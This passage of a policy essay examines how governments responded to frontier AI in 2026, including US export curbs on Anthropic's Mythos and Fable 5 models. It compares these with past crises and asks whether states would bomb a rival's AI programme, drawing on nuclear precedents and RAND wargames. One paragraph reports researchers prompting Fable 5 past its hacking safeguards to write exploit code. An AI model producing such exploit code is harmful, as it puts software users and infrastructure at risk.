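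At the end of April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, bringing the total to roughly 120. It cited security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Euro-area finance ministers discussed the problem on 4 May, when The Next Web reported that no European government had access, although Britain's institute had tested the model. OpenAI offered European banks GPT-5.5 as a substitute, according to Payment Expert (2026).

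On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Its first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, which would give defenders only a short head start.

### Claude Fable 5 and the eighteen-day ban

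Trump signed an executive order on frontier models the same day, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs officials to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. Under its terms, nothing in that section authorises compulsory licences for releasing AI models.

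Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of trusted organisations, had fewer. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

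Lutnick's letter required a licence to export the models or transfer them within the country, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An administration official told Axios that another company claimed it could bypass the safeguards, and that the government had already asked Anthropic to delay the release without success. The official also said the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences. Jacob Helberg later similarly said the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

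Anthropic disputed the evidence. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers who had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested older and weaker models on the same flaws. Many could find them, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, but if it is correct, blocking foreigners from Fable 5 did not keep this particular ability from them.

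The government approved a partial return of Mythos 5 to American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, quick reports of misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. DW reports that Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to steps such as proactively dealing with security problems. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

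Eighteen days was very little time to strengthen a government's computer systems. The ban was more useful for bargaining with Anthropic, which agreed to much of the early testing that Washington's executive order had left voluntary. The lasting effect on foreign customers was that they knew Washington could take a model away on a Friday evening without warning. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) called the ban "a great move for China", because it made Chinese developers' own chips and freely available models look safer.

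China's government did not retaliate. In August, Chinese officials worried that the United States could use models like Mythos as weapons, and they asked why Anthropic would not let China use Mythos for ordinary purposes, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*. Leicht mentions press reports that the National Security Agency might already have used Mythos in offensive operations, which gave their suspicion some support. China prepared countermeasures but had no immediate plans to use them, because it wanted a friendly atmosphere for Xi's visit to Washington in September. The Next Web adds that Chinese officials hoped for a "win-win" tone at the AI talks before the visit. By October, the arrangement that had begun with about 50 chosen organisations had become a regular programme, in which security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to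 Anthropic's strongest models.

### How quickly governments acted

The delays in the table are counted from the event itself, except for Japan, where they are counted from the industry's complaint in June 1985, and offshore finance, where they are counted from Kennedy's request in April 1961.

| Case | First official response | Main later measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | President plays it down, 5 days | New research agency, 4 months | US reached the Moon first, but overbuilt missiles against a gap that did not exist |
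| Japan's memory chips | Trade agreement, 15 months | Tariffs, 22 months | US regained the overall lead, and South Korea took over memory |
| Offshore finance | US tax law, 18 months | Automatic exchange of account data, 56 years | Less evasion, but havens kept their business |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | Navy warns staff off the app, 4 days | H20 ban, 79 days | Reversed after about 3 months |
| Kimi K3, 2026 | Threats and accusations, 6 days | Limits on rented chips, 4 months | Too early to tell |
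| Claude Mythos and Fable, 2026 | Warning to banks, same day | Ban on foreign access, 66 days | Lifted after 18 days in return for closer cooperation |

Officials moved fastest when they could act alone, by issuing a warning or writing to a company, but they could undo such measures almost as easily. Creating NASA required legislation, and the automatic exchange of bank data required agreement among many governments. Both have lasted. A lightly regulated country planning years ahead might therefore expect loud objections immediately but no serious obstacle until later, and then only if the larger states stayed united.

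These cases can't show how often a sudden gain provokes a response, because they are well known partly for the responses they provoked. Taiwan's rise in chip manufacturing left the United States more dependent on one foreign supplier than it had ever been on Japan's memory makers, yet it caused no comparable dispute for decades. TSMC grew gradually and made chips for American companies instead of competing with them. A lightly regulated country with advanced AI might also escape notice for a long time if it were equally useful to its neighbours.

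The United States is also the main responder in every row of the table. It is large enough to speed up development at home and controls many of the inputs that other countries need, so its record provides little evidence of what Brazil or India would do. None of the gains made a whole economy grow many times faster, and the results of the AI cases could still change. The table also leaves out governments that responded to a rival's weapons programme with bombing or sabotage.

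## Would a government attack?

Governments have often considered bombing another country's nuclear programme but have seldom done it. Those decisions, and exercises in which people play out an AI crisis, are the closest evidence on whether a government would attack an AI programme. In theory, a state may attack when it expects a rival to become much stronger soon, but several states have held back while a rival acquired nuclear weapons.

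### When governments held back

In 1946, when no other country had atomic weapons, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make them before that country became a threat. But the United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and little idea where the Soviet nuclear sites were. In May 1949 a committee of officers concluded that the planned atomic attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. Soviet troops could still have advanced into Western Europe after such an attack.

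American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one that August, and the Americans found out because a weather plane picked up radioactive dust a few days later. In 1950 the navy secretary and the general who headed the Air War College spoke publicly in favour of preventive war. The Truman administration disowned the navy secretary's speech, and the Air Force suspended the general.

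China was a weaker target. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study the next year argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the military balance enough to justify the risks, and that China could rebuild anyway. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack, and China tested one a month later.

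The test showed that American analysts had been wrong to expect a plutonium bomb. China had used enriched uranium, so an attack on the supposed source of plutonium could have left the source of the bomb's uranium intact.

The United States also considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994. North Korea was small and poor, but its artillery could hit Seoul, and the United States made a deal with it instead. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

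### When they attacked

Several attacks on nuclear sites came during wars that had started for other reasons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* recounts that Israel approached Iran in 1977 about jointly attacking Iraq's nuclear facilities. Iran became interested only after Iraq invaded it in September 1980. Days later, Iranian jets returning from another raid hit Iraq's Osirak reactor but did little damage. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr in 1984 and several more times before the war ended. Once two countries are fighting, bombing a reactor has far fewer additional consequences for the attacker than it would in peacetime.

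Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor in peacetime on 7 June 1981. Eight F-16s destroyed the French-built reactor before it was fueled. Israel wanted to strike early because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The UN Security Council condemned the raid unanimously, and the United States briefly held back some fighter aircraft it had promised Israel.

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria had built in secret with North Korean help. Israel had first asked the United States to bomb the reactor. President George W. Bush declined because American analysts were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that it belonged to a weapons programme. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president not to retaliate.

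Sabotage came before bombing in Iran. Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet damaged about a thousand of the machines Iran used to enrich uranium. Investigators and journalists have attributed the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither has formally admitted responsibility. Iran replaced most of the machines within months.

Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025. On 22 June American aircraft dropped 14 of the heaviest bunker-busting bombs on two enrichment sites. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the campaign and at an American base in Qatar. The attacks delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months according to an early American intelligence assessment, or by one to two years according to a later Pentagon estimate. Inspectors could no longer confirm where Iran kept about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The United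 States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, so the first campaign put off another war by at most eight months.

### What sets the attacks apart

Famous cases may give a misleading picture of what makes an attack likely, so Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, compiled every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They tested which conditions were statistically associated with these cases. Including plans as well as attacks gives them more cases to compare, but some governments document their plans better than others, and historians can disagree about which plans were serious.

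As *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* explains, three conditions make a nuclear programme look more threatening:

- The two states have fought each other before.
- The state seeking nuclear weapons is highly autocratic.
- Their foreign policy interests diverge.

The threat of retaliation and international condemnation mattered less than earlier writers had assumed. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states would accept serious consequences if they thought a particular country's bomb would be dangerous enough.

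Israel's attack on Syria and the 2025 attacks on Iran came after the period in their data, and both fit the pattern. But the three conditions don't make an attack certain. By the early 1980s, India and Pakistan had fought three wars, and Pakistan was ruled by a general. India reportedly considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at the time. Instead, the two countries agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, an encouraging precedent for the similar pledge on AI that Mazarr proposes.

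Sobek, Foster and Robison argue that a nuclear weapons programme changes a state's bargaining position slowly, which gives its rivals time and reason to settle their grievances by force before the programme is complete. They find support for this in data on when armed conflicts begin. If an AI programme moved from harmless to decisive within months, rivals would have the same reason to attack but much less time to do so.

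These studies are more relevant to a haven than to China. Fuhrmann and Kreps looked at attacks on states without nuclear weapons, whose retaliation would have been painful but survivable. Their finding that retaliation does little to deter attackers is therefore a poor guide to whether a government would bomb a data centre in China or the United States, which both have nuclear weapons.

### Did the raid on Iraq work?

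Supporters of preventive attack often cite Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, because Iraq never got a nuclear weapon and France never rebuilt the reactor. When the United States went to war with Iraq in 1991, it did not have to worry about an Iraqi bomb. Dick Cheney, then the US defence secretary, later thanked the commander of Israel's air force for making the war easier.

Critics reply that the reactor was a poor way to make a bomb and that the raid pushed Iraq towards a better method. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, argues that Iraq's programme had been drifting before the attack and that Iraq had not firmly decided to build weapons. After the raid, Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist from detention and began a secret effort to enrich uranium. An Iraqi scientist, Khidhir Hamza, said the staff grew from 400 to 7,000, though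 some of his other claims proved unreliable. *Attacking the Atom*, by Kreps and Fuhrmann, cites two other sceptical articles, including Richard Betts's "The Osirak Fallacy".

The dispute is mainly over what Iraq would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor. The raid certainly closed off one route to a bomb, and ten years later Iraq still hadn't completed another. But other countries had been watching the reactor, and they largely missed the program that replaced it. The American target list included two Iraqi nuclear sites when the air war began in 1991, and inspectors later found more than twenty.

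An attack on AI could backfire in the same way. A government that had left AI mostly to private companies might respond by taking their best engineers, moving the work underground and putting the army in charge. The attack would have delayed the commercial programme, which the attacker could partly observe, but led to a military programme hidden from it.

### RAND's exercises

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival's AI programme, so RAND asks people to imagine doing so. Rich Girven describes a series of two-hour "Day After AGI" exercises with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. In the first year or so, RAND ran 52 sessions using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 hours of play, which implies about 13 players a session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of such simulations.

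In Robot Insurgency, a scenario that RAND ran four times, players act as the US president's most senior security officials. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, staff suggest responses, and the players recommend one to the president. Another scenario, Cyber Surprise, presents a different kind of crisis.

*Two Moonshots*, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, is the game closest to a rival suddenly gaining advanced AI. Players first heard from American intelligence that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI already and wanted the government's help.

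Players often favoured investing in American AI and relaxing energy regulations. Some suggested letting AI companies use sensitive or even classified data. RAND's published key takeaways include no recommendation to bomb China's programme, but they show that some players seriously considered measures that could help American AI while making a crisis with China more dangerous.

How seriously players responded depended on what they thought getting advanced AI first would bring. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about AI harming humanity would have given up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they meant different things by AGI.

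This weakly supports Burdette and Demelash's claim that leaders' beliefs about being first affect the risk of an attack. The beliefs were not randomly assigned, so the players who expected a decisive advantage may already have been more hawkish. Six sessions of average size would also have involved only about 80 people. The scenario isn't a very hard test either, because China has only a plan and an American company soon claims to be ahead. Players might behave differently if China had AGI and the United States did not.

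People who have worked in government can show in an exercise which questions officials would ask and where they would get stuck. The players in *Two Moonshots*, for instance, wanted a quick way to check whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. But players don't face retaliation or spend weeks arguing with allies and lawyers before a strike, so the exercises can't show how often a real government would attack. Girven says they are meant for preparation rather than prediction.

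*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that American officials hold an exercise on when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The possible measures range from diplomacy and spying to cyberattacks and physical force. In case China develops AGI first, the paper also recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer it, which would be far less dangerous than bombing.

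### Reactors and data centres

Most of the differences between an AI programme and a reactor make attacking the AI programme less useful, at least against a great power. The entries for AI in this table are inferences, since no government is known to have attacked a data centre to stop AI development.

| | Nuclear programme | AI in a great power | AI in a haven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Large buildings, sometimes with an unclear purpose | Data centres are visible, better training methods are not | Visible, and foreign suppliers know what they delivered |
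| Concentration | Often a few critical sites | Many sites, some of them abroad | Probably a few sites |
| Rebuilding | Usually years | Months to years, using domestic supplies | Impossible without foreign chips |
| Copies | Uranium can be moved but not copied | Models can be copied anywhere | Models may belong to foreigners or be free to download |
| Foreigners on site | Sometimes the supplier's engineers | Few | Foreign owners and some of their staff |

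Companies can build data centres quickly. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days. By Epoch AI's estimates, if an attacker destroyed all the chips at Huawei's Horinger campus, Huawei could replace their computing power with about six weeks of its 2026 output. The buildings and power supply would take longer, and China's other developers would have to wait for their chips. Even so, one successful raid would probably delay China by months rather than years.

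The United States would have to bomb Malaysia, among other countries, to destroy the computing that China rents abroad. It has the simpler option of denying those data centres new chips.

An attacker could never be sure it had destroyed every copy of a model, because a developer can store a finished model on a handful of disks and keep copies in several places. Iran's missing uranium could also have survived the loss of the plants that made it, but uranium is heavy, radioactive and impossible to copy. Bombing data centres could still limit how many copies ran at once, which matters if a country needs millions of AI workers to run its factories or do its research.

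Having foreign workers at a site may deter an attack, but not reliably. Israel bombed Osirak on a Sunday, hoping the French engineers would be away, but one was killed. In June 2025 Israel did not attack the Bushehr reactor, and President Vladimir Putin said Israel had promised that the Russians working there would be safe. The two cases suggest that the workers' home country matters more than their number, since Russia could do Israel serious harm while France could only complain.

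### Is a haven more exposed than China?

A haven is easier to attack than China. None of the countries bombed in the peacetime cases above had nuclear weapons. A haven would also have fewer data centres and would need foreign help to replace them.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with the other to stop "ostensibly harmless activity". They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as nobody has seen it. But they think either country might risk nuclear war to keep the other from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A country would be most likely to take that risk if it could clearly see that the other's AI was improving itself very fast.

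Another concern is that an AI race could turn a crisis over Taiwan, which China claims, into a war. This could happen without any government deciding to attack an AI programme, and the fighting could still cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips.

A weak country isn't necessarily a likely target. Of Fuhrmann and Kreps's three conditions, the United Arab Emirates clearly meets only autocracy. It has not fought the United States, and the two cooperate against Iran. The United States can also cut off the country's supply of chips without attacking. China meets all three conditions, since it is autocratic, fought the United States in Korea and disagrees with it about a great deal, but its nuclear weapons make an attack riskier.

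A haven seems more likely to lose a data centre to a hostile neighbour, during a war over something else, than to a great power that fears being outgrown. Iran named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target. An expensive site partly owned by American companies is a tempting target in a war with the United States, whether or not Iran expects AI to cause explosive growth. The raids on Osirak in 1980 and Bushehr in 1984 also took place during a war over other things.

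Governments could become more willing to attack a lightly regulated country if its output doubled every year. The United States accepted a Chinese bomb in 1964 partly because its officials expected it to make little difference. A country that might soon have better weapons than everyone else would be harder to accept, even if it had always been friendly, and the nuclear record has no comparable case.

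### Would governments notice in time?

Intelligence agencies have both underestimated and overestimated nuclear programmes. They expected the Soviet bomb later than it came and missed most of Iraq's secret work in the 1980s, but in 2003 they wrongly concluded that Iraq had active weapons programmes. American satellites photographed the Syrian reactor building long before analysts knew what it was. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says several Manhattan Project scientists came to think overestimates of German and Soviet progress had made their own work less cautious.

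The same paper describes a similar mistake in the reaction to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. People treated the model as a sudden leap, but later analysis suggested that they could have predicted its performance from existing trends in computing power.

AI is in some ways harder to judge than a bomb. A nuclear test leaves radioactive dust, but CNAS warns that AGI's arrival may not be a single event or one that others can observe. Rendall and colleagues say current assessments of AI's abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Foreign governments can test a model once it is public, as the British and Americans did with Kimi K3, but they can't test one that its developer keeps for internal research, which may be the model that matters most if AI is improving itself.

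An invented example shows how often a frightened government could be wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival is about to pull far ahead, and that analysts raise the alarm in 80% of the years when this is true and 10% of the years when it isn't. In 1,000 years, they would give 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about seven alarms in ten would be false. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would bring that down to about one in five. That risk of error might be acceptable for delaying a shipment of chips, but it is very high for starting a war.

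Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the study of attacks on nuclear programmes, argues in the Perry World House collection that a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives is more dangerous than AGI itself. States could miscalculate because they don't know what their rivals can do or intend. She thinks faster and more open development would shorten that period. Openness seems more useful than speed, because analysts with less time to check a warning would probably make more mistakes. Fear of attack also discourages openness. Karl Mueller lists hiding AI facilities among the ways to deter an attack, but a rival that can't see them has to guess what they contain.

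CNAS recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI and important thresholds in models' performance. This should work better for a haven, which depends on imports, than for China. If a country doubled its factories and power stations every year, other governments would see the construction. They might disagree about what it meant, but at that pace a haven the size of the UAE would need years to rival the United States, so they would have time to check before deciding whether to use force. They might get no warning if a rival developer found a much better way to train models.
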